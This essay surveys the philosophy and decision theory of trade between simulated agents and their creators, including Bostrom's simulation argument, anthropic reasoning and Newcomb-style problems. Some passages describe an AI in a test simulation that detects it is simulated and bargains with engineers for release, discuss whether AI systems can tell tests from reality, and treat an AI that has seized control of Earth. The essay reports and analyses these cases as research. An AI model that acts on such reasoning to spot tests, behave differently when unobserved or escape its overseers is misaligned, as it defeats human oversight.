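# Trade between simulated agents and their creators, and whether it can affect the world outside

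## What would it mean for simulated agents to trade with their creators?

Trade between simulated agents and their creators is a hypothetical exchange in which the inhabitants of a simulated world act as its creators would like, and the creators reward them. Philosophers and decision theorists are interested in it because it bears on the more general question of whether someone who lives inside a simulation, and cannot see or reach beyond it, can still affect what happens outside.

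A simulation here is a computer process that reproduces a world in enough detail to contain agents, meaning things that form beliefs and choose between actions. The creators (many authors say "simulators") are whoever runs the process and can watch it and intervene in it. The outside is the world that contains the creators' computer, and it may have creators of its own. Most later discussion of whether we are simulated draws on Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), which points out that simulated people could build computers and run further simulations on them, as one virtual machine can run inside another. Base reality, which Bostrom calls the "basement level", is a world that nobody simulates.

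As Bostrom remarks, creators have godlike powers over their simulation. They can monitor everything in it, control everything its inhabitants see, and break its physical laws. If an inhabitant notices something wrong, the creators can erase the memory, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again.

Bostrom assumes that a mind could run on silicon as well as on brain tissue, so that simulated people would have experiences. Trade doesn't require experiences, only an agent whose choices depend on what it expects them to lead to. Existing software can be such an agent in simple settings. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), a paper on AI agents in games that involve simulating some of the players, points out that an AI program runs in much the same way on a computer as in a simulation on that computer. Such a program has good reason to consider whether it is simulated, because somebody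 is running the simulations.

### How a choice inside could matter outside

The simplest way for a simulated agent to affect the outside world is for someone outside to read the result of the simulation and act on it. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer study games in which one player can pay to simulate another, for example when the other is an AI agent whose source code the first player has. The first player can then use the simulated agent's move to decide how far to trust the real one. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes a predictor who simulates a person's thoughts to forecast their choice, then puts a million dollars in a box or leaves it empty according to the forecast. If the simulation is good enough, the simulated person's decision causes the money to be there. The simulated person gets nothing in return and may never learn of it.

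Creators may also treat an agent according to what it does. Bostrom observes that people who cannot be sure they live at the basement level have to consider that their creators might reward or punish them, perhaps on moral grounds, and that an afterlife becomes a real possibility. The reward could be a better life inside the simulation or something outside it, such as resources that the creators devote to the agent's goals. Creators may also react for other reasons. *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* argues that we should neither simulate our ancestors nor run experiments to find out whether we are simulated, since either might lead our creators to shut us down, partly to save computing resources.

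A different kind of link exists if some agent outside the simulation has the same decision procedure and evidence as the simulated agent. The two will then choose alike, although no signal passes between them. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both return 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so someone who reads the answer on one can be fairly sure of the answer on the other. Decision theorists agree that the choices match, but disagree over whether the simulated agent should treat the other agent's choice as a result of its own.

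Finally, the agent might leave the simulation, either because the creators let it out or because it finds a way. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes such a case. Engineers test a proposed AI system in a simulated environment, and the system works out that the environment is simulated. It offers to act for the engineers in the real world if they alter its simulated world to suit its goals. The engineers might well be tempted, since they know how useful the system could be. Whether the system would want to leave for its own sake depends on its goals. A human stuck in a simulation would want to escape because human motives concern the real world, but a program whose goal refers only to the simulation would value the outside only as a means to that goal.

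### Trade, gifts, tests and threats

In a trade, each party gives something because it expects something in return. If creators provide every inhabitant with a pleasant afterlife regardless of what they did, that is a gift, and expecting it gives the inhabitants no reason to do one thing rather than another.

A test is harder to distinguish from a trade. Engineers who test an AI system in a simulated environment want to know how it behaves, and they may build or scrap it depending on the result, but they have offered it nothing. To the agent, a test and a trade may look the same, because in both cases its fate depends on its conduct and its creators stay hidden. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, an essay on simulations that would give strong agents a motive to protect weak ones, describes creatures whose creators observe them in every detail, though the creatures may never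 realise who their creators are. An agent in that position can only guess whether its creators have offered it a trade.

A threat is a commitment to make another party worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other, and to accept some loss in doing so, unless that party complies. In an example from LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory* (a theory explained below), Alice announces that if Bob steals from her, she will hunt him down and beat him up. Doing so would take Alice time and trouble and leave Bob worse off than if he had never met her. Creators who promised to torture disobedient agents would be making a threat in this sense, but creators who merely withheld a bonus would not. The comparison with never having dealt with the other party is hard to apply to simulated agents, because they would not exist without their creators.

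Trade can be direct or indirect. In direct trade, the creators want something that the simulated agents themselves produce. Suppose the creators run a world full of mathematicians and want a proof of some theorem that is useful outside the simulation. They reward whoever finds the proof with a longer life.

In indirect trade, the creators have no use for what the simulated agents do. They reward the simulated agents so that other agents, who are not simulated but cannot tell whether they are, will behave the same way. Shops use mystery shoppers in a similar way. The owner gains nothing when an assistant is polite to a mystery shopper, but if the owner rewards that politeness, and the assistants cannot tell a mystery shopper from an ordinary customer, they will be polite to everyone.

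### Not knowing which agent one is

Indirect trade works only on agents who are unsure of their own position. Suppose that nine simulated agents and one unsimulated agent wake up in identical-looking rooms with identical memories, and that all ten know this. Each knows how many agents there are and what is happening to all of them, but not which of the ten it is. A belief about this is called a self-locating belief.

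Without further information, it seems natural for each agent to put the probability that it is simulated at nine in ten. Bostrom defends the principle that if a fraction x of all observers with experiences of our kind are simulated, and we have no information about whether our own experiences are more likely than others to be simulated, then our degree of belief that we are simulated should be x. He limits the principle to the question of which observer one is, and does not claim that people should spread their belief evenly over any set of hypotheses they know little about. His simulation argument addresses what x might be in our own case.

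### Newcomb's problem and three theories of choice

What an agent should do, given such beliefs, depends on how it ought to weigh the results of its choices. The standard case for comparing answers is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds a thousand dollars. An opaque one holds either a million dollars or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that the agent would take that box alone. The payoffs, in dollars, follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*:

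| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Neal counts fifty-seven years of debate over this table without a consensus.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best causal effects. The predictor has already made its forecast, so nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box. If p is the probability that the box is full, taking it alone is worth 1,000,000p dollars on average and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so taking both is better by a thousand dollars whatever p is. Critics object that people who reason this way usually leave with a thousand dollars, while the others leave with a million. Defenders of CDT reply that the set-up rewards irrationality. They can add that, before the forecast, it would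 be sensible to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is still a mistake once the boxes are on the table.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. Yudkowsky and Soares give the predictor an accuracy of 99 per cent, so an agent who takes one box can expect 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars, and an agent who takes both can expect 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box. With these sums, it would do so at any accuracy above 50.05 per cent. The usual objection to EDT is the smoking lesion, an imaginary case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Standard EDT recommends not smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion, although refraining does nothing to prevent the cancer.

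Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) hold that an agent's decision procedure may run in more than one place, and that the agent should choose as if setting its output in all of them. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor bases its forecast on a model of the agent, so the agent treats the forecast and the act as two results of one calculation and takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but it contains no model of the agent, so an FDT agent smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it a main advantage of their theory that a single rule gets both cases right. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a reply to their paper, traces the disagreement to their practice of judging a pattern of behaviour by how well the agent fares, whereas on the orthodox view a rational person can predictably end up poorer.

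Dai (2009) proposed UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which asks the reader to imagine being an AI's program, S, that receives an input X and returns an output. S returns the same output wherever any part of the world runs it on X, and so does any program logically equivalent to S. UDT also ranks whole policies by how good they looked before any evidence came in. Dai illustrates this with a predictor who tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for 100 dollars. On tails, the predictor pays the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads can only lose by paying, so CDT and EDT agents refuse, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. A UDT agent pays, because the policy of paying is worth on average 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars more than refusing.

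### Trade without contact

Acausal trade is cooperation between parties who can neither communicate nor affect each other, where each acts on a prediction of what the other does. The EA Forum's *Acausal trade* calls it speculative. Two civilisations might, for example, be too far apart for any signal to pass between them, but each could use few resources to make something the other values. If each can predict the other well enough, and each will do its part only if it predicts that the other does too, both may get more of what they want.

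Trade with creators fits this description only in part. Creators can watch what a simulated agent does and reward it afterwards, so they do not have to predict its actions. The agent's action causes the reward in the ordinary way, through the creators' observation of it. But the agent cannot observe the creators, so it has to work out whether they exist, what they want, and whether they would keep a promise it may never have heard.

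Indirect trade also involves an unsimulated agent, whose behaviour the creators want to influence. They may have no contact with it, since it might live in a part of the universe they will never reach, or in another course of history. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) considers his own proposal for indirect trade basically the same as acausal trade. He finds it simpler to think about in terms of simulations, but grants that calling it trade is a useful reminder that the creators give up resources they could have used for something else.

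### One planet for ten

The running example is a simplified version of Matolcsi's proposal, which concerns an AI that has seized control of the Earth. An agent controls a whole world. It has reason to think that some creators run simulations of agents in exactly its position, and that these creators want it to leave one inhabited planet alone. If the agent is simulated and complies, the creators give it ten planets outside the simulation. If it is simulated and does not comply, they stop it, and at best it gets a computer to keep running on. If it is not simulated, no creator is watching it or will reward it for complying.

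| | Agent is simulated | Agent is not simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the planet alone | Ten planets outside | Its whole world except one planet |
| Takes the planet | No planets outside | Its whole world |

The creators cannot announce these terms inside the simulation, because an agent that heard no announcement could then conclude that it was not simulated and take the planet. The agent has to infer the offer from what it knows about the sort of beings who might simulate it. Matolcsi says he published his proposal mainly to supply evidence for that inference.

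Timing matters for a similar reason. If an agent could first find out whether it was simulated, it would spare the planet only in a simulation, and the creators would gain nothing from the trade. Matolcsi therefore requires the agent to bind itself, by altering its own code, before it becomes clever enough to find out, and he counts an attempt to find out first as a refusal. An unsimulated agent bound in this way will keep sparing the planet even after it becomes confident that no reward is coming.

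The example assumes that the agent values planets outside its own world. If its goals referred only to the simulation, like those of the program in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, it would not value ten outside planets for their own sake, and the creators would have to offer it changes to the simulation instead.

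## How probable is it that an agent like us is simulated?

An agent certain that it lived in base reality would have no reason to act on an offer to simulated agents. The usual argument against such certainty is Bostrom's simulation argument, and most later work on the probability of being simulated criticizes, repairs or builds on it.

### Bostrom's argument

The argument's first premise is that a mind could run on a computer as well as on a brain. Its second is that a technologically mature civilisation, which Bostrom calls posthuman, could run a vast number of ancestor simulations, meaning simulations of the whole mental history of a species like ours. He estimates that all the human brains that have ever lived performed 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second. Such a computer could do all of that computation within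 a millionth of a second.

Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, f_I the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and N the average number that an interested civilisation runs. Let H be the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman. An average civilisation then accounts for H unsimulated people and f_P × f_I × N × H simulated ones. H cancels, and the simulated fraction of all people with experiences like ours is

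f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, that one in a hundred of those runs ancestor simulations, and that each of these runs a million. Then f_P × f_I × N = 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, and f_sim = 100/101, or about 99 per cent. If each ran only ten thousand, the fraction would be one half. (Cancelling H assumes that civilisations which run simulations had about as many people in their past as civilisations in general. Bostrom and Kulczycki published a patch for this gap in 2011.)

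Since N could be enormous, f_sim is close to one unless f_P or f_I is close to zero. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true:

- almost no civilisations at our level become posthuman;
- almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor simulations;
- almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated.

He does not claim to know which is true, and seems to give each about a third of his credence. He then applies the indifference principle from the previous section, which says that our credence in being simulated should match the simulated fraction if we have no other relevant information. He compares this to carrying a stretch of junk DNA with no visible effects. If 60 per cent of people carry it and I have not been tested, I should be 60 per cent confident that I carry it. Someone who gives a combined 70 per cent to the two alternatives on which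 simulations are rare must therefore give about 30 per cent to being simulated.

### When the number of simulations is unknown

The indifference principle applies to an agent that knows the simulated fraction. An agent that doesn't know how many simulations there are must also decide whether its own existence is evidence about the number, and two rules give different answers. Under the self-sampling rule, the agent should reason as if it were randomly chosen from all the actual observers in some reference class. Under the self-indication rule, it should also give more credence to a possible world the more observers with its evidence that world contains.

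Suppose creators toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, there is one unsimulated agent and no simulation. If it lands heads, there are also nine simulated agents, and all ten agents have the same evidence.

| | Probability of heads | Probability of being simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1/2 | 1/2 × 9/10 = 0.45 |
| Self-indication | 10/11 | 10/11 × 9/10 = 0.82 |

Both rules have problems. The results of self-sampling depend on which observers one puts in the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose it. Self-indication can make a person almost certain, without any empirical investigation, that the universe contains a huge number of observers, merely because a larger population makes it more likely that someone has that person's evidence.

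### Can we trust our evidence?

Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, argues that no version of the indifference principle will support Bostrom's conclusion. He imagines a perfectly rational person, Rat, who believes that over 90 per cent of people like her are simulated. Last night she stubbed her toe while listening to bootleg recordings, watching baseball and thinking about the simulation argument, and she is confident that nobody else has had quite that experience. Weatherson coins the word "suman" for anyone who is either a human who has had the experience or a simulated person who has not. Since almost nobody has had it, nearly all simulated people are sumans, and so are over 85 per cent of all people. Rat doesn't know whether she is a suman. If she applies the principle to both properties, she must be over 90 per cent confident that she is simulated and over 85 per cent confident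 that she is a suman, so at least 75 per cent confident that she is both. But Rat knows that she has had the experience, so she cannot be a simulated suman.

One could restrict the principle to what Rat should believe before she considers her own evidence, and add that this evidence has no bearing on whether she is simulated. Weatherson sees no good reason to accept the added claim. On some theories of evidence, a person who sees a dagger has different evidence from one who only seems to see it, and a person whose evidence includes the irritation of her eyes can't be a program without eyes. He concludes that Rat may reasonably be confident that she is human even if she knows that most people like her are not. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects more generally that indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty by assigning a definite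 probability where there is no basis for one.

Bostrom replied in *The Simulation Argument*. He and the philosopher David Chalmers hold that a person in a detailed enough simulation does have real eyes, so having eyes doesn't prove that they aren't simulated. Bostrom also argues that if we know almost everyone's perceptions are misleading in some respect, we can't rely on our own in that respect. I find this more persuasive for an artificial agent than for Rat.

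An AI system whose makers often test it in artificial environments can't treat its inputs as proof of where it is. If Weatherson is nonetheless right, an unsimulated AI could know of a million simulated AIs in its position and still reasonably ignore them, which is a problem for creators.

Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, finds a different weakness in Bostrom's argument. Bostrom needs good evidence about the physical limits of computing to show that ancestor simulations are feasible, but his indifference principle applies only if we lack good evidence that we have physical hands. Birch thinks it odd to trust physics that far while doubting one's own hands. If we are simulated, the computers and physical laws we study belong to the simulation, and the creators' may be quite different.

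Birch argues that the powerful computers we think possible do not set a lower bound on our creators' computing power. A machine that runs a simulated computer must be at least as powerful as that computer, but the creators need not simulate these computers. They only have to give one observer the impression that such computers could exist, which takes far less computing power. Birch allows an exception for someone who has reason to believe that an exact mental duplicate of her is simulated in the same world, because she and her duplicate would share true beliefs about computing. He thinks ancestor simulations are unlikely to contain such duplicates.

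Birch notes that Bostrom retreats in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2008) to the weaker claim that either we are simulated already, or our evidence about computing is sound and one of the three alternatives holds. Birch replies by changing the DNA example. Suppose someone tells me that 60 per cent of people carry the sequence, but only non-carriers can rely on what they hear. He doubts that I should then be at least 60 per cent confident that I carry it.

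Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, gives an argument that needs only evidence about what to expect if we are unsimulated. He asks what ratio of simulated to unsimulated people we should then expect among people on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth. He proves that the odds that we are simulated are at least as high as that expected ratio, assuming that the odds should equal the ratio whenever it is known and that the rest of our evidence is irrelevant.

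In his example, an unsimulated person gives 90 per cent to there being no simulated people, and 10 per cent to there being a hundred for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Now compare the ways things could be for someone who doesn't know which kind of person she is:

| | Relative weight |
|---|---|
| No simulations exist, and I am unsimulated | 9 |
| Simulations exist, and I am unsimulated | 1 |
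| Simulations exist, and I am simulated | 100 |

The odds of being simulated are ten to one, although an unsimulated person would think it unlikely that any simulations exist. In Birch's DNA example, the same reasoning gives odds of at least 60 to 40 of being a carrier, provided that when the 60 per cent figure is true, carriers hear it as often as non-carriers do.

How much this helps depends on the choice between self-sampling and self-indication. In the table, worlds with simulations have 101 of the total weight of 110. If both kinds of world have the same number of unsimulated people, someone who accepts self-sampling must start out 92 per cent confident that simulations exist to reach these weights. If she started from 10 per cent, she would give only about 10 per cent to being simulated. Someone who accepts self-indication and starts from 10 per cent reaches odds of ten to one that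 she is simulated. Thomas's theorem holds under both rules, but a small chance of very many simulations yields a high probability of being simulated only under self-indication or something like it.

Thomas himself worries more about the assumption that our other evidence is irrelevant. We ordinarily think we know that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless, but creators would need fewer resources to simulate a small inhabited region and fake the rest. If we count this knowledge as evidence, it lowers the probability that we are simulated. Thomas tentatively suggests that we may know only that the universe *appears* vast and lifeless, which would be equally true in a simulation.

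He also disputes the claim by Bostrom and Preston Greene (*The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*) that discovering or running many simulations should make us confident that we are in one. Suppose that people in base reality run 100 simulated worlds, and each of those runs 100 more, which run none. About 99 per cent of all worlds then contain no simulations, so finding simulations in our own world could be evidence that we are in or near base reality.

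### Could anyone run such a simulation?

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Vazza (2025) calculates how much energy it would take to simulate our surroundings under our own physics. He assumes that a region can hold at most about one bit of information for each Planck area of its boundary, and multiplies the number of bits by the least energy a computer must dissipate to erase one. A Planck area is a square with sides of one Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale at which current physical theories are expected to break down. By this measure, the visible universe doesn't contain enough energy to store a full description of another like it. Starting a full simulation of the Earth would take as much energy as converting the entire mass of the stars in a typical globular cluster into energy would release, and each further time step would take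 about as much again.

A coarser simulation would need fewer resources. Vazza uses the coarsest grid consistent with observations of high-energy neutrinos that have passed through the Earth. Storing the initial state would then take only as much energy as the Sun radiates in two minutes, but he calculates that running the simulation fast enough would require unattainable computing power. He concludes that no universe with the same properties as ours could simulate ours, but grants that one with very different physics could.

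Edge and Brown (2026) dispute the relevance of Vazza's paper in a commentary, and they object in their essay *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* that Vazza does not address Bostrom's basic premise. Bostrom's figures cover the computation in human brains, with microscopic detail filled in when somebody looks, whereas Vazza's three cases model a physical region. Vazza's limits would matter most for creators like those in Matolcsi's proposal, who live under the same physics as the AI they want to influence, but even they would need only enough detail to keep the AI from noticing that it is simulated.

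Wolpert's work concerns logical possibility. *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024) assumes the physical Church–Turing thesis, that a computer program could in principle reproduce any physical process. It then applies Kleene's second recursion theorem, which shows that a program can obtain and run a copy of its own code, to prove that we could mathematically be a simulation run by ourselves. There would be two identical instances of us, and asking which was really us would make no sense. The Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025) reports further results from his later paper, that two universes could simulate each other and that a chain of nested simulations need not lose computing power at each level or come to an end.

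Creators could therefore live under different laws from ours without logical difficulty, as long as those laws are also computable. The results don't cover creators whose physics isn't computable, and they don't give a probability that any creators exist.

By contrast, *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal et al., 2025) claims to rule out simulation altogether. It argues that some physical truths cannot be derived by any algorithm, while every simulation is an algorithm. The argument would apply whatever physics the creators had, provided that their simulation was algorithmic. *Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025) replies that proving truths about a system differs from running it. For example, any laptop can run Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, but no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern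 whether all the cells will eventually die.

### Counting copies or weighing them

So far, the probability of being simulated has come from counting people. Thomas assumes that the number of people in his reference class is finite, because ratios aren't well defined in an infinite universe. We would then need a measure that gives each world or copy a weight, and a simulated copy may get less weight than an unsimulated one.

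Soares argues that the hypothesis that an agent is simulated deserves far less weight than the hypothesis that it is not. He considers an AI that has taken over the Earth, in a universe where quantum events produce many branches of history. He weighs each hypothesis by the information needed to specify it, with each extra bit halving the weight. Specifying an unsimulated AI requires the physical laws, the initial state and the branch. Specifying a simulated AI requires the same information for its creators, plus which of many possible AIs they chose to simulate. If that choice takes N bits and the unsimulated hypothesis has probability p, the simulated one has probability of roughly p × 2⁻ᴺ. For N = 100, the factor 2⁻ᴺ is below 10⁻³⁰. The creators would have to run about 2ᴺ simulations to offset it, and they could not give ten planets to every AI in that many simulations.

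Matolcsi replies that the AI is no better than its creators at working out which worlds physics produces. It knows the strength of gravity on its planet, how many eyes its makers have and what their names are. Some of these facts might be very unlikely in base reality, but the AI can't tell, so they don't help it work out whether it is simulated. Suppose that civilisations lose control of AI in half of all branches, and that in the other half they each run two simulations of an AI taking over. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so Matolcsi thinks the AI should put the probability that it is simulated at two-thirds, whatever odd details it observes.

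A smaller case illustrates the disagreement. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe a planet, giving 1,024 possible combinations, and physics produces only one of them. There is one unsimulated AI, and creators who can't work out the right combination run two simulations with combinations picked at random. An AI that also can't work it out should assign a probability of two-thirds to being simulated. An AI that could work it out, and found that its own planet had the right combination, would expect an average of only 2/1,024 simulations with that combination for each unsimulated world, so its probability of being simulated would be about 0.2 per cent.

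Soares thinks the AI is entitled to assume that its surroundings are what physics produces, even if it lacks the computing power to check. He compares the creators to someone trying to describe a gas that was once compressed into the corner of a chamber. They could easily write down a plausible current arrangement of the particles, but hardly any such arrangement would return to the corner if the physics were run backwards. He admits that his inference feels like an inelegant trick, and that there is no accepted theory of how a mind much smaller than the universe should reason here. Under the usual treatment of ignorance, Matolcsi has the stronger argument as long as the AI really can't do the calculation. His requirement that the AI bind itself early also supports his argument, because a young AI is unlikely to understand the distribution of real worlds better than an advanced civilisation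 does.

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, avoids putting a probability on which copy he is. In 2010 he suggested regarding oneself as all of one's copies at once and choosing for all of them, with more weight on those whose choices matter more. He leaned then towards acting mostly as the copy in base reality. Fifteen years later he weighted his influence through simulated copies and through unsimulated ones about equally, for four reasons:

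- There are probably universes with far greater computing resources than ours, and so more simulations containing him than he had thought.
- Creators could have many motives besides an interest in their ancestors, acausal trade among them.
- He has been fortunate in ways that seem likelier if he is in a simulation.
- Humanity is handling the arrival of advanced AI badly, which makes trying to influence base reality less worthwhile.

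The last of these concerns how much his choices can achieve in base reality, and it would hold even if he had learnt nothing about how many simulated copies he has. Dai calls the whole assessment a best guess and says these matters are very hard to reason about.

### The probability that trade requires

Even if an agent is probably simulated, it can trade with its creators only if they want the particular act it is considering, can observe it, and will reward it. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent confident that it is simulated, as in the worked example of Bostrom's formula, but thinks that only one simulation in a hundred has creators who would give it ten planets for sparing one. If it spares the planet, its probability of receiving the reward is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1 per cent. The other simulations might be run for historical research or entertainment, by creators who don't care what happens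 to the planet.

The probability of being simulated can also be much higher for one kind of agent than for people in general. Creators who want to influence AIs that seize power can simulate just the moment when such an AI decides what to do with its planet, rather than all of human history. In Matolcsi's example, there are two simulated takeovers for every real one. If all the creators reward sparing the planet, an AI making that decision has a two-thirds chance of being in a simulation that offers the reward, even if nearly everyone else who has ever lived was unsimulated.

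## What do the main decision theories advise an agent who may be simulated?

Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) describes a man who has to choose without knowing which of two people he is. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable base on the moon, ready to destroy the Earth with a bomb. He gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages. It says that the Force has created a duplicate of Dr. Evil, called Dup, in a replica of the base. Dup has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, so he is reading the message too. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

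Elga thinks Dr. Evil should surrender, even if his base is impregnable and he doesn't care what happens to a duplicate. Dr. Evil and Dup both remember growing up as Dr. Evil, and both know that one of them is misremembering, so neither can use the memory to tell who he is. Each should therefore be exactly 50 per cent confident that he is Dup, and Dr. Evil's plans aren't worth an even chance of torture.

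To show that 50 per cent is the right figure, Elga considers a man named Al. While Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him and toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. The coin has no effect on the duplication. The man who wakes up knows all this, and wonders whether he is Al and how the coin landed. Elga claims that he should be 10 per cent confident of heads, and should stay 10 per cent confident if he learns that he is Al. More controversially, Elga claims that 10 per cent is still right if the man learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. Only one set of credences satisfies all three claims:

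| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| He is Al | 5% | 45% |
| He is the duplicate | 5% | 45% |

Elga defends the controversial claim by changing the story so that only one man wakes up. The researchers let Al wake up if the coin landed heads and the duplicate if it landed tails, and they keep the other in a coma. Someone was bound to wake up with these memories, so Elga thinks that waking up gives the man no evidence about the coin. If he could trust his memory of being Al, he would conclude that the coin had landed heads, and he would be wrong nine times out of ten. A critic can reply that someone who already thought himself more likely to be Al would take waking up as evidence of heads, so the story will persuade only people already inclined to treat the two men alike.

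In his reply to Elga, Weatherson attacks indifference principles in general. He also argues that they tend to produce incoherent beliefs in some paradoxical cases. Infinitely many duplicates would be such a case, because if each duplicate had the same probability, the total could not be 100 per cent.

Elga is "not entirely comfortable" with the conclusion that Dr. Evil should surrender, because the same reasoning would make the fate of the Earth depend on a race to create brains in vats. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with brains that have the same experiences as him and will be tortured if they surrender. With 200 such brains, he would be 99 per cent confident of being one of them when the message came, and should not surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains that will be tortured if they don't surrender, and Dr. Evil with millions of his own.

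Elga's principle covers only people who exist in the same possible world, so an agent that isn't sure it has creators still needs self-sampling, self-indication or some other rule.

### Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor

Surrendering makes sense for Dr. Evil even under causal decision theory (CDT). If he is on the moon, nothing he does will affect his duplicate, Dup, but if he is Dup, surrendering will cause his captors to treat him well. CDT can recommend that an agent who may be simulated deal with its creators for the same reason.

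Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, begin with a predictor who makes the forecast in Newcomb's problem by simulating the agent. The agent can't tell whether it is the real one or the simulated one. If it is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the opaque box. If it is real, taking one box costs it a thousand dollars. An agent that gives each possibility a probability of one half should therefore value taking one box by

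0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500 dollars

more than taking both. A CDT agent would take one box as long as it gave more than about 0.1 per cent to being simulated. This assumes that the simulated agent wants the real one to have the money, because the simulation may end as soon as the predictor has read the result.

CDT and FDT agents both take one box. The FDT agent thinks its decision settles both the forecast and the real choice, while the CDT agent thinks it is either in the simulation that produces the forecast or facing the real choice, and that its decision settles only one of them.

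The choice between self-sampling and self-indication matters when the agent doesn't know whether the predictor ran a simulation. Suppose the predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulated agent takes one box. On heads, it runs no simulation and fills the box at random, so its forecasts are right 75 per cent of the time overall. There is one agent on heads and two on tails, which resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, where experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget the first waking. "Halfers" think that on waking she should give heads a probability of one half, as self-sampling implies, while "thirders" say one third, as self-indication implies. In the predictor's case, a halfer gives a probability of one quarter to being simulated and a thirder gives one third.

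If the transparent box holds $1,000, halfers and thirders who follow CDT both take only the opaque box. If it holds $400,000, they choose differently. Taking only the opaque box then yields $750,000 on average, while taking both yields $250,000 + $400,000 = $650,000. A thirder calculates that taking only the opaque box has an expected gain of 1/3 × $1,000,000 = $333,333 and an expected loss of 2/3 × $400,000 = $266,667, and so takes one box. A halfer calculates a gain of 1/4 × $1,000,000 = $250,000 and a loss of 3/4 × $400,000 = $300,000, takes both boxes, and ends up $100,000 poorer on average than the thirder.

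### When can causal decision theory match the best policy?

The thirder's success is an example of a general result that Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997. If every other party whose behaviour depends on the agent's is an exact copy of the agent, the policy that looks best in advance is compatible with CDT and self-indication. A policy is compatible with CDT if an agent who expects to follow it can't gain by departing from it in a single act. Cooper and colleagues ask whether the result still holds when the other parties only resemble the agent or predict it imperfectly.

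They describe another party by a dependence function, F(p), which gives the probability that it will cooperate if the agent cooperates with probability p. Suppose the other party runs three simulations of the agent, looks at what the majority do, does the same with probability 5/6, and otherwise does the opposite. Then

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

An agent that meets a party with this dependence function can reason backwards from the function and treat the party as though it ran three simulations of the agent, even if the party is only a person who thinks in a similar way. The agent can then allow for the possibility that it is one of the three simulations.

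In their example, twins named Dorothea and Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, because a drug makes her forget the first occasion, and she counts as silent only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea's payoff is 3 if both are silent, 5 if only she testifies, 2 if both testify and 0 if only Theodora does. If Theodora's behaviour on each occasion follows the formula above, there are six imaginary simulations of Dorothea and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea assigns a probability of 1/7 to being the real one.

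CDT then permits three policies: staying silent with a probability of about 0.88 (average payoff about 2.19), staying silent with a probability of about 0.36 (about 1.68), and always testifying (about 2.08). The first is the best policy available to Dorothea, and the second is the worst. CDT permits the second because silence and testimony have equally good causal effects at 0.36, so she gains nothing by changing a single choice. CDT with these beliefs therefore allows the best policy but does not favor it over the other two.

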